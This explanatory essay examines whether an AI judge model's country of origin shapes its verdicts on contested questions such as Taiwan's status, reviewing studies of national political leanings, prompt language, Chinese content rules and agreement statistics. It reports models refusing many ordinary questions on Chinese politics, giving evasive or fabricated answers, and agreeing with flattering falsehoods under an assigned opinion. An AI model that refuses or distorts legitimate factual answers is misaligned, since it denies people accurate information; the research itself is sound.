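# Home-country politics in AI evaluators: whether a judge model's national origin shapes its verdicts on contested questions

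## What an AI evaluator does and where a country's politics could enter

An AI evaluator, or judge, is a model that scores or compares texts, usually answers from other AI models. Developers use its verdicts in place of human ratings to compare models and to train new ones. This practice, called AI feedback, is cheap and fast, and anyone can check the verdicts when the task is arithmetic or computer code. Verdicts on political questions often cannot be checked this way. A contested item is a question or text on which informed people disagree because their political or cultural values differ, not because one side has its facts wrong. A judge that must choose the better of two answers to such a question may in effect be taking a side. Developers in the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Arab countries all build models that can serve as judges, so it matters whether a judge's origin,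 the country where its developer is based, shapes its verdicts.

Taiwan's status is a good example. The People's Republic of China (PRC) claims the island as part of its territory, while the Republic of China (ROC) has governed it since 1949 and has its own elected government, military and currency. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about this, including "Is Taiwan a country?" Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring reflects the ROC's position. Two replies to a question about Taiwan's status could both be fluent and to the point but disagree. Answer A might call Taiwan an inalienable part of China, while Answer B might describe a self-governing state with its own constitution and president, which the PRC also claims.

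A judge receives the question, both answers and an instruction. The developers of the Swiss model described in *Apertus* (2025) told their judge to "determine which is better". The judge returns A or B without giving reasons. Ko's scoring rules would fail A because "inalienable part" is on a list of disqualifying phrases. A grader committed to the PRC's claim would fail B. A cautious grader might prefer a third answer that declined to discuss politics, but Ko's rules count that as soft censorship. The stated author of a text can also change the result. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner gave one pro-sovereignty text 85% agreement when the prompt credited it to "a person" and 0% when it credited "a person from China".

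### How AI feedback works

Judges come in two kinds. One is an ordinary language model with grading instructions in its prompt. The other is a reward model, which learns from preference comparisons to give each answer a number. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, sets out how the learning goes. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The reward model assigns each answer a score R, and the gap between the scores yields a predicted probability that a person would choose A over B:

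$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

If a reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that people will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the answers people chose become more probable. The scores therefore reflect the preferences of the people who made the choices. If nine in ten of them preferred answer B to a question about Taiwan, a well-fitted reward model would put B about 2.2 points ahead. With raters from elsewhere, the same procedure could put A ahead, and it includes no check that would detect the difference.

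The Apertus developers used both kinds of judge. For ordinary topics they used Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and trained on 26 million preference pairs. They considered it unsuitable for controversial topics, since off-the-shelf reward models generally don't account for the values of a particular population. For those topics they wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, placed it in the prompt of Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and had the model rate each answer from 1 to 9. The prompt ended, "Don't think or explain. Answer with only the number." The developers then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, so 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 would make 7.4. A Chinese model therefore scored how well answers on divisive questions fitted a Swiss charter. The developers tested the judge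 by making progressively worse versions of a good answer and checking that the scores fell. This check shows whether the judge can tell good answers from bad, but not how it chooses between two competent answers on opposite sides of a question.

To train a model with a judge, developers sample several answers to a prompt, have the judge score or compare them, and adjust the model towards the ones that did well. In the simplest version that Patel describes, the developer trains only on the top answer. Other methods keep every answer and weight it by its score. The Apertus team sampled ten reference answers per prompt, converted scores into percentile ranks within that group, and used a penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Percentile ranks preserve the order of the answers but not the distances between their scores, so among answers of equal quality, a slight but consistent political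 lean in the judge produces the same ranking as a strong one.

In Patel's non-political example, a scorer that happens to favour verbose answers may lead the model to always write long ones. A preference for one account of Taiwan could in principle pass from scorer to model in the same way, but only experiments can show whether it does in practice.

The same verdicts also rank finished models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented American model family, lists scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark judged by a language model, beside results in mathematics and coding. On AlpacaEval, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 74.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size scored 75.6. With a gap that small, the judge's preferences could decide the order. Some researchers check whether their results depend on the judge. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared training methods with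 a Chinese judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash score three of the models again, and the main conclusion held. That is reassuring about general open-ended tasks but provides little evidence about political ones.

Developers also use judges' scores to decide which texts enter a training set. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jury Duty* that these uses affect one another, because a judge's cultural lean carries over into the metric that guides the next round of training. Outside AI development, people use models to grade essays, moderate social media and screen job applications, as the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* notes.

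### Describing a position and preferring one

An AI evaluator can give a descriptive verdict, such as "This text takes the PRC's position," or an evaluative one, such as "This text is the better answer." A supporter and an opponent of the PRC's claim could both accept the descriptive verdict, but they would disagree about the evaluative one, which is the kind that training rewards.

Bias researchers mostly ask judges for descriptions. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in international conflicts, the American model Claude Opus 4.5 reads pairs of responses, scores five dimensions of bias from 0 to 3 and names the country that any inconsistency favours. The study repeated the scoring with GLM-4.7, a Chinese model, and got consistent rankings of the tested models. However, the two kinds of verdict are not always easy to separate. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda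 & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate answers for Chinese-state propaganda. Such a rating is a description in form, but people in Beijing and Taipei would dispute whether a given sentence is propaganda or a plain statement of fact.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) asked a model for evaluative verdicts. Its prompts gave the model a neutral account of a historical event and two national viewpoints on it, then asked which viewpoint was correct. The model could also reply that both were wrong or both equally right. A prompt that asks only which answer is better doesn't offer those options.

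People who agree when describing something can disagree widely when evaluating it. Lee and colleagues had five American and five Chinese annotators rate 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings. The two groups gave almost identical answers when asked how American or Chinese each image was. Their answers had almost nothing in common when the questions were evaluative, such as whether a convenience-store meal looks good. The size of this split does not generalise, because the researchers picked many of the items to divide the groups and none concerned politics. But the result does show that a judge can agree with both groups' descriptions while agreeing with only one group's evaluations.

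### What "home-country ideology" could mean

Calling a judge's verdict "Chinese" or "American" can mean at least four things. One is that the verdict follows the government's line, such as the PRC's claim to Taiwan. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) tests models with paired statements, one matching the PRC's position and the other the constitutional and governing reality of the ROC. The second set was delicate to write. Under one reading of the ROC's constitution, the state is the Republic of China and Taiwan is the area it now governs, whereas a 1999 resolution of the Democratic Progressive Party holds that Taiwan is itself a sovereign country, named the Republic of China. So even a country's own position may be disputed within that country.

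A country's politics could also mean its public opinion, which may differ from its government's position. The Apertus team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about its charter and found average agreement of 97.3% among those who took a view. The survey asked about broad principles, such as preventing harm and communicating respectfully, so it does not show whether residents would have scored particular answers the way Qwen3-32B did.

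The developer's policy could also affect a model's verdicts. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used four models to rate encyclopedia articles for neutrality, notes that Anthropic trains Claude to be "politically even-handed". That policy is the company's choice, and another American company could choose differently.

The last place a country's politics could enter is training text written in its language. In an audit of 740,000 Chinese web documents, Ko found that passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters, the mainland's script, used the PRC's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters, the script used in Taiwan. Script is an imperfect guide to where a text comes from, since Singapore and Malaysia also use Simplified characters and Hong Kong uses Traditional ones. More importantly, an American developer that trains on Chinese web pages takes in this material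 too.

A country's politics can enter a judge model at several points. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, brings in whatever framing is most common in that text. Human ratings bring in the raters' preferences. Written rules reflect the priorities of whoever drafted them, and they are hard to draft well. Ko later concluded that scoring rules for Taiwan questions, including those in the earlier benchmark, treated some of the ROC's own terms as warning signs.

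Laws apply to developers directly. Chinese regulations, as Ko quotes them, require generative AI services for the public to "adhere to the core socialist values" and forbid content that would "incite the splitting of the country". A judge model used only inside a laboratory is not obviously a public service, so these rules may not cover it. They could still affect a judge model indirectly if a company trains a model for its public service and other people then use it for grading.

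The last route by which a country's politics could enter is the judge's prompt, the only one that the user of a finished judge fully controls. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* included a condition in which the prompt told the model it was a Chinese patriot. A charter or a list of forbidden phrases in the prompt can influence the judge more subtly. If an American and a Chinese judge disagree about Taiwan, an observer cannot tell from the disagreement alone which of these routes produced it.

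### Measuring agreement

Comparisons between judges, or between a judge and people, rest on a few statistics. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It flatters raters when one label is common. Suppose two judges each mark 90 of 100 answers as unbiased and 10 as biased, and match on 86. If they had handed out labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on about 82. Cohen's kappa removes the part that luck explains:

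$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.22$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the 86% raw agreement is weak once corrected for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related statistic that also handles graded scales and more than two raters.

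Correlation (r) suits numerical scores and measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, whether two raters' scores rise and fall together. It ignores constant gaps, so a judge that always scores one point above another correlates with it perfectly. Mean absolute error includes these gaps because it is the average distance between the two raters' scores, in points of the rating scale. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the American and Chinese evaluations correlated at −0.12 and differed by an average of 1.77 points on a five-point scale. The judges' country of origin shifted their relative closeness to the two groups by only about 0.10 of a point.

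How closely two judges appear to agree can depend on the statistic used. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 labelled and scored 27,828 answers. Their labels matched at least 88.6% of the time on every topic, with the lowest rate on climate change. On gun control, however, their scores for the stance of the answers correlated at only 0.400. A low correlation can mean that the judges disagreed, or it can mean that the answers hardly differed. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) cites work showing that overall correlations can hide systematic disagreement between models and people, and favours measures that correct for chance. No measure of agreement can show that a judge is neutral, because two judges with an identical lean would agree perfectly.

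### The dispute

Researchers disagree about whether models differ politically by country of origin, and about whether any differences come from the developer's country or from something that tends to accompany it. Most of their evidence concerns stance, the position a model takes in its own answers. Stance may be a poor guide to verdicts, because a model that declines to say whether Taiwan is a country can still favour one answer over the other when the prompt requires a choice.

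The national-origin view is that models "reflect the ideology of their creators", a claim that *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) traces to work including a study of political figures led from Ghent University. The language view is that the prompt's language and the training text in that language matter more than the developer's country. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that questions in Korean often drew answers aligned with Korea's position. The shared-values view is that models from different countries lean much the same way. *PowerBench* (2026) found that American and Chinese models leaned in the same direction, although its researchers had expected geopolitical bias to follow the developer's country.

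## The view that models carry the outlook of the country that built them

The national-origin view holds that the people who build a model, often in one country and under its laws, pass on enough of their politics to make its leanings predictable. On this view, Chinese models favour China's government, Russian models favour Russia, and American and European models favour liberal values. If that is right, a developer who chooses a judge model from one of these countries also gets some of that country's politics.

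The broadest evidence for this view comes from what models write about people. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models: six from the United States, four from China, three from Russia, two from France, and one each from Germany, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Israel. The journal article keeps the models and headline numbers of their 2024 preprint but changes some of the wording. The preprint refers to a model's "moral assessment" of a person, while the journal article mostly refers to a rating of how positively the model portrays that person.

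### How the Ghent study measured ideology

A model asked directly for its political opinions can give different answers when the wording of the question or the order of the options changes. The Ghent team instead asked models about people. They took 3,991 names from Pantheon, a database of notable people drawn from Wikipedia, and kept only those born after 1850 who were still alive after 1920. Each person also needed a Wikipedia summary in all six official languages of the United Nations: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Just over half were politicians or soldiers. The rest included diplomats, activists and celebrities such as the footballer Romelu Lukaku.

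The researchers tested each model in two stages for each person, in every language the model supported. They first gave it a simple prompt, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." Then they opened a new conversation, pasted in the model's own description as something "someone" had written, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose from five options, from "very negative" to "very positive". In the published example, Claude described Snowden and then rated its description neutral. This rating is a descriptive verdict, since the model judges what attitude the text conveys and not whether Snowden deserves it.

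The team converted the five options into scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They treated each pairing of a model and a language as a separate respondent, which gave 77 respondents and 307,307 pairs of answers. They kept 257,417 of these pairs after removing refusals, descriptions that didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary, unusable ratings, and people whom too few models could describe in a given language.

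To get from individuals to ideology, the researchers used 61 tags adapted from the Manifesto Project, which codes the promises in political parties' manifestos. GPT-4 read each person's English Wikipedia summary and assigned tags for positions such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union. A respondent's score on a tag is its average score for everyone who carries the tag:

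$$\bar{s}_{r,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} s_{r,p}$$

Here s is the score that respondent r gave person p, and P_t is the set of people with tag t. If four people had a tag and a respondent gave them 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, its score on that tag would be the average, 0.75. Each respondent is represented by a list of 61 such averages.

The team then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the next most important direction, and so on. The first component accounted for 54.7% of the variance among respondents, and Buyl and colleagues describe it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounted for 11.3% and ran from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world order. These descriptions are the researchers' interpretations of which tags are associated with each end of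 a component. The two components leave about a third of the variance unexplained.

### Differences between regions

The two models from Arab countries, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, were at the nationalist extreme of the first component. Google's Gemini was far toward the progressive end, as was Teuken when prompted in French or Spanish. Teuken is a German model that its developers designed to reflect European values.

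On average, Western models gave relatively high scores to people tagged for human rights, equality, peace, minority groups and civic-mindedness, and relatively low scores to those tagged for nationalisation, Marxism or support for Russia and the Soviet Union. Arab models gave lower scores to people tagged for human rights, equality and peace, and higher scores to those tagged for centralisation or involvement in corruption. Russian models favoured people tagged for anti-imperialism, nationalisation and support for Russia, but they also favoured both supporters and critics of the United States, which the researchers found somewhat contradictory. Chinese models were most distinctive in their low scores for critics of the People's Republic of China.

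These contrasts are relative, because the researchers subtracted the four-region average from each region's score on each tag, so the values sum to zero. Suppose three regions scored 0.72 on human rights and the fourth scored 0.60. The average would be 0.69, so the chart would show the fourth region at −0.09 and the others at +0.03, even though those three scored the same. The gap between Arab models and the rest was the largest in the study, so it may account for part of what looks like a distinctively Western enthusiasm. That gap is also based on two fairly small models.

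The most vivid support for this view comes from a narrower comparison. The team compared Chinese models prompted in Chinese with American models prompted in English and listed the people on whom they differed most. Among these people, those the American models favoured were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and those the Chinese models favoured were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. A newspaper reader who knew nothing about AI could have guessed most of this. But the comparison changes both the developer's country and the prompt language, and it shows only the 20 largest differences in each direction.

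### Differences within a country

American models, all prompted in English, also differed from one another. Gemini was more favourable than the others to people associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, centralised authority and economic self-reliance. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok more than Gemini, while Meta's resembled Gemini.

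Alibaba's Qwen scored people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups higher than other Chinese models did. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favored people associated with economic strategy and central planning. Relative to other Chinese models, the two also leaned in opposite directions on the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest the reason is commercial, since Baidu serves a domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete on international leaderboards.

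These splits fit the study's title, which refers to creators rather than countries. They also make nationality a less precise guide for choosing a judge. Someone who wants an American judge still has to choose between Google's model and xAI's, and someone using a Chinese judge could get different politics by switching from Baidu's model to Alibaba's.

### Objections to the Ghent study

Each model rated only its own descriptions. If two models wrote almost identical accounts of Snowden, but one rated its account positive and the other rated its own neutral, the study would record different attitudes to Snowden even though the models differed only in how they rate text. Self-rating can also hide a lean, because a model that treats its own country's view as neutral might write a glowing portrait of a national leader and rate it neutral.

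Buyl and colleagues considered two alternatives. A single model could have rated every description, but its ideology would have coloured all the results. Having every model rate every description would have separated the effects of writing from those of rating, but the team judged this too expensive. Their choice is defensible for a study of ideology in general, but it leaves out the most useful evidence about judges, because no Chinese model rated an American model's text, or the reverse.

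OpenAI's models did much of the processing too. GPT-4 assigned the tags, GPT-4o checked the descriptions and GPT-3.5 extracted ratings from untidy answers. Every respondent faced the same tags, so a mistaken tag cannot by itself create a difference between countries, but it can affect which differences are visible. The researchers did not systematically check the tags against human judgement. The models also used the rating scale differently. Teuken, for instance, chose "very negative" unusually often, so its outlying position may reflect its use of the scale as well as European values.

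A larger limitation is that the study did not try to identify causes. A developer's location affects the training data, the languages a model supports and the moderation policies it must follow. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six languages in the study. The average for Russian models therefore partly reflects the use of Russian, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of a model's origin from the effect of the language it answers in.

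Finally, the team ran its queries between 11 November and 12 December 2024, on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that are now several generations behind. Their successors may have the same leanings, but the study didn't test them. The differences may also have been modest. Tijl De Bie, one of the Ghent researchers, told the news site PsyPost that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could still matter given how widely people are likely to use these models (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

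### Whether the lean comes from the developer

The national-origin view would be stronger if a lean appeared at a stage the developer closely controls. Bladon and Bent (2026) looked for this in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* by comparing the base and chat versions of seven models: four from Chinese developers, two from American ones and one from the French company Mistral. A base model has only been through pretraining, while a chat model has also been through post-training, in which the developer uses examples, ratings and rules to teach it how to respond.

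Their test asks for something close to an evaluative verdict. In one scenario, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down, killing the crew. A claims a navigation error, and B says the incursion was deliberate. The model must choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' names and roles so that a habit of choosing the first option would not look like a political preference. They kept only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which models usually reversed their answer when asked the opposite question, as a real preference requires.

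They reported the results as log-odds:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{P(\text{China})}{P(\text{other country})}$$

A value of 0 means the model is equally likely to side with either country. The base version of Qwen 2.5 scored −0.15, or a 46% chance of siding with China, which was statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The chat version scored +2.91, or about 95%. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen mainly on Chinese text, as Bladon and Bent say, the text alone did not produce a preference that this test could detect.

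In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction that its developer's location would predict. All three Western models moved against China, as did one Chinese model, Yi, while the other three Chinese models moved towards it. With only seven pairs, a simple count of the directions is not statistically significant (p = 0.125), although a test that also uses the size of the shifts is (p = 0.032). Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly favouring China. Baichuan and GLM finished close to neutral, on opposite sides of it, and Yi finished at −0.72. The paper's title therefore claims more than its results support. They show that post-training produced a strong national preference in one prominent model family, but base models may also hold leanings that a forced choice between A and B doesn't reveal. Training text can also shift a model's leanings. Fortune (2026)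 describes an experiment in which extra training on state-scripted material led a model to call China democratic.

### Government rules on political content

Developers do not make all these decisions freely. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Besides requiring "core socialist values", the Measures require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before launch, as Pan and Xu (2026) describe in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. The company must also ensure its training data are lawful, and prevent illegal content by screening outputs and retraining the model. Article 17 applies the assessment and registration to public services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Companies that break the rules face penalties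 under China's cybersecurity and data laws.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, actively enforces the Measures. It recorded 238 completed filings in 2024. By November 2025 the total had reached 611 services and 306 apps, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, an analysis from a Central European institute for Asian studies. Between April and July 2025 the regulator ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". In its public account, it credited Baichuan with stricter standards for collecting web data and other companies with better blocking of politically sensitive content. The law therefore affects both a model's training data and the filters on its output.

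A model can keep some of its original political outlook after a company in another country retrains it. In *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, Ito and Takaguchi (2025) examined Chinese models that Japanese companies had retrained and found that some still gave politically correct answers by Beijing's standards. A judge model's official origin could therefore be misleading, since a company in Tokyo or Paris can put its own name on a model first built in Hangzhou.

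In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order in July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order applies to government purchasing, whereas the Chinese Measures govern whether a company may offer its service to the public at all. The order could still influence the models the public uses, because a developer may find it simpler to train one model for all its customers. It cannot explain the American results from Ghent, which predate it by more than seven months.

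Buyl and colleagues are sceptical of rules that require neutrality. They argue that people disagree about what is neutral, so whoever enforces the rule can impose a preferred ideology and call it neutral. They would rather regulators require transparency about design choices and prevent a few models from dominating the market.

### Refusals and errors about Chinese politics

Pan and Xu tested whether Chinese models behave as the 2023 rules suggest they would. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (two versions of Llama 2 and three GPT models), so the study compares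 China with the United States, not with the West in general.

When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time, and two never refused. The CEIAS analysis gives the range for Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

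The evidence on errors is more mixed. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, for example by failing to say that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, fell within the same range as the GPT models. Some of the errors were evasive. One Chinese model described internet censorship as lawful management that keeps the online environment clean, without mentioning the Great Firewall. Other errors were fabrications, such as one model's claim that Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, was a Japanese nuclear weapons scientist.

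Censorship isn't the only possible explanation. Chinese developers might have had weaker technology, different customers or training text with gaps in it. Pan and Xu offer three reasons to think these are not the whole story:

- On 30 less sensitive questions, such as those about regulations or top leaders, the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller. Weak technology should have hurt the answers to these as well.
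- Models of both origins refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.
- ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before the 2023 rules took effect.

The last of these is the weakest because it rests on a single model, whose academic origins may also explain its openness. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. Their study is observational, and according to its supporting information, they wrote the questions in June 2023, so the questions omit later controversies.

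These findings apply only loosely to judges. A model's refusals don't show which answer it would pick as a judge. The errors may be more informative. A judge that took Liu Xiaobo for a Japanese scientist could mark down the answer that described him correctly, which would be a factual mistake rather than a difference in values. But the judge would see both answers, and it might recognise the right one even if it would never have written it.

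### Favouritism towards leaders and countries

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rate their home country's leaders above others, as they should if they simply took its side. In March 2025, they asked GPT-4o, Grok, the French model Mistral and DeepSeek to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. They also asked for ratings of several countries and the United Nations.

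All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. The American and French models also rated Xi Jinping negatively, but DeepSeek did not. DeepSeek rated both Xi and Putin significantly higher than the other three models did, and it rated Xi higher still when the questions were in simplified Chinese. It still consistently rated Macron above Xi, rated Xi slightly below neutral on human rights, and rated Taiwan and Japan highest of the places on the list.

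Whether DeepSeek favours China therefore depends on the comparison. It rates Xi more favourably than other models do, but no more favourably than it rates foreign leaders. Chang and colleagues suggest that much of its training text came from English-language sources, and that this pulled its ratings towards Western opinion. The comparison with other models matters more for judging, because replacing one judge with another changes the ranking of answers only where the two differ.

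The other models fit the national-origin view less well. Mistral, a French company's model, did not rate Macron higher than its competitors did. Grok rated Zelenskyy very highly while its owner, Elon Musk, was publicly hostile to him. Neither the developer's nationality nor the owner's opinions predicted these ratings.

Chang and colleagues found one possible sign of deliberate intervention. When they asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, the intermediate text it produced before its final answer included the phrase "avoiding commentary on domestic policies". The final answer was firmly supportive of his leadership. The researchers take this as evidence of an explicit restriction, but the model could also have learned the habit from cautious examples, since the text doesn't show where the restriction came from.

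In a further experiment, closer to judging, the researchers told DeepSeek and GPT-4o to hold a particular opinion of a leader, from 1 to 5, and then asked how far each agreed with false statements about that leader. As the assigned opinion improved, both models agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as the claims that Putin rides bears and that he knelt before Xi in Moscow. The assigned opinion had a weaker effect on agreement with hostile falsehoods, especially in GPT-4o. A political preference therefore changed the models' verdicts on whether statements were true. But the preference came from the prompt, so the result shows only what a partisan judge might do. It doesn't show that any country's models are partisan enough to do it unprompted.

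### Russian and European models

There is less research on Russian models, and much of it concerns refusals to answer. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models handle questions about political figures, found that GigaChat and YandexGPT refused often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. In the Ghent data, GigaChat answered a question about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny by saying that it would rather change the subject. These patterns suggest that the developers had a domestic audience, and perhaps domestic authorities, in mind. But models from other countries can also be more cautious about their own politicians. The version of Google's Gemini with safety filters refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries. Some of the refusals in the study also reflected ignorance, with the model answering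 that it didn't know the person.

*Generic visuality of war?* (2025) found a similar contrast between two image models, the Russian Kandinsky and the American Midjourney. It tested both on prompts about Russia's war against Ukraine. Midjourney produced an image for every prompt, including ones about a fictional NATO occupation of Ukraine, while Kandinsky answered only 51%. Kandinsky also blocked some prompts about the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities, which is the Kremlin's term. A filter that blocks even the official account seems designed to avoid the subject altogether, and it would not clearly lead a judge model to favor that account.

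The European evidence covers only a few models. Teuken's progressive scores fit its developers' stated aim, subject to the caveat about how it used the rating scale. Mistral's results depend on the prompt language. In the scenarios used by Bladon and Bent, the post-trained Mistral model sided against France when prompted in English (log-odds −1.46) and with France when prompted in French (+0.45). No other post-trained model showed as large a swing towards France. Even this result is uncertain, because in English the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, and the researchers had to infer its preference from that 9%.

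The clearest counterexample to the national-origin view comes from *Friend or Foe?* (2026), which tested four open models that share a base but have had further training for different language communities. The study questioned them in Ukrainian, Russian and English about ten contested narratives from the war in Ukraine, including Russia's claim to Crimea and its denials of atrocities at Bucha and Mariupol. The Russian-oriented model rejected Russian disinformation most strongly, and the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted it least when the questions were in Russian, which is the opposite of what the national-origin view predicts. Adapting a model to a country's language evidently does not give it the views of that country's government, or even of most people who speak the language.

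## The view that language and training text matter more than nationality

The language view holds that much of what looks like national ideology in a model comes from the language of the prompt and the text available in that language. If Chinese web pages describe China's government more favourably than English ones do, a model trained on both may give a more favourable answer in Chinese, whoever built it. An American-built judge model evaluating text in Mandarin could then favour Beijing as much as a Chinese-built one evaluating text in English.

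The Ghent study could not settle whether language matters more than nationality because, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge, the regional divide in their data generally matches the divide between the regions' main languages. To separate the two, researchers have to ask models from several countries the same questions in more than one language.

### Telling a stance from mere agreement

In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested five Chinese models, five American ones and one from the French company Mistral. Most of the team works at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The questions covered Taiwan, Xinjiang, the South China Sea, trade, technology, China's Belt and Road investment programme, and the dollar's standing against the BRICS group of emerging economies. Each question had two opposite wordings, and each model answered both 64 times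 in English and 64 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,712 responses.

The opposite wordings deal with acquiescence, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the prompt asserts. Suppose a model agrees that an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability than to undermine it. It may favour the American position, or it may just be agreeable. So the researchers also asked whether the commitment would do more to undermine stability than to preserve it. The model had to choose between "strongly agree", "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree", with no neutral option. The researchers converted each answer to a scale from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), reversing the sign where agreement favoured China. If s₁ and s₂ are a model's scores on the two wordings, then:

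$$\text{net bias} = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{swing} = \frac{|s_1 - s_2|}{2}$$

A model that agrees with both statements about Taiwan scores +1 and −1, so its net bias is 0 and its swing is 1. A model that agrees with the first and disagrees with the second scores +1 both times. Its net bias is 1, and its swing is 0 because its position stayed the same when the wording changed.

Mistral was the most agreeable of the 11 models, but its net bias was +0.045, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qwen's was −0.73, a clear lean towards China. If each question had been asked with only one wording, Mistral's agreeableness could have looked like a political position.

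The method cannot detect every kind of agreeableness, because it cannot distinguish a model that readily agrees with pro-China claims, however they are worded, from one that holds a pro-China position. The scale also gives 0 to both balanced answers and refusals. ByteDance's Seed model stayed neutral or declined in 57.7% of its responses, and in about 80% of those on the Belt and Road. When it did take a side, it averaged −1.70, close to the pro-China end of the scale. A judge that has to pick A or B could not stay neutral or decline.

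### How much origin and language each explain

The five Chinese models averaged −0.75 and the five American models +0.12. Every Chinese model scored below every American model, but the American scores ranged from −0.28 for Gemini to +0.52 for GPT-4o-mini. Zero is only the midpoint of these seven questions, so a model that scores near it isn't necessarily neutral.

All 11 models leaned further towards China in Mandarin than in English. The average shift was −0.84, and the smallest was −0.49. The team repeated the questions in Portuguese to check whether any foreign language would have this effect. The average shift in Portuguese was only −0.12, so most of the effect is specific to Mandarin.

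The language shift is almost as large as the 0.87 gap between Chinese and American models, and the two effects roughly add together. If the average shift applies equally to both groups, a typical American model scores about −0.30 in Mandarin and a typical Chinese model about −0.33 in English, which is too close to tell from the scores alone which model came from which country.

Guey and colleagues also measured how much of the total variation in responses each factor explained. Topic accounted for 9.2%, origin for 9.1% and language for 8.8%, while the choice between opposite wordings accounted for just 0.13%. The first three shares are about equal, but together they explain only 27% of the variation. Much of the rest comes from differences between models from the same country and from random variation between repetitions.

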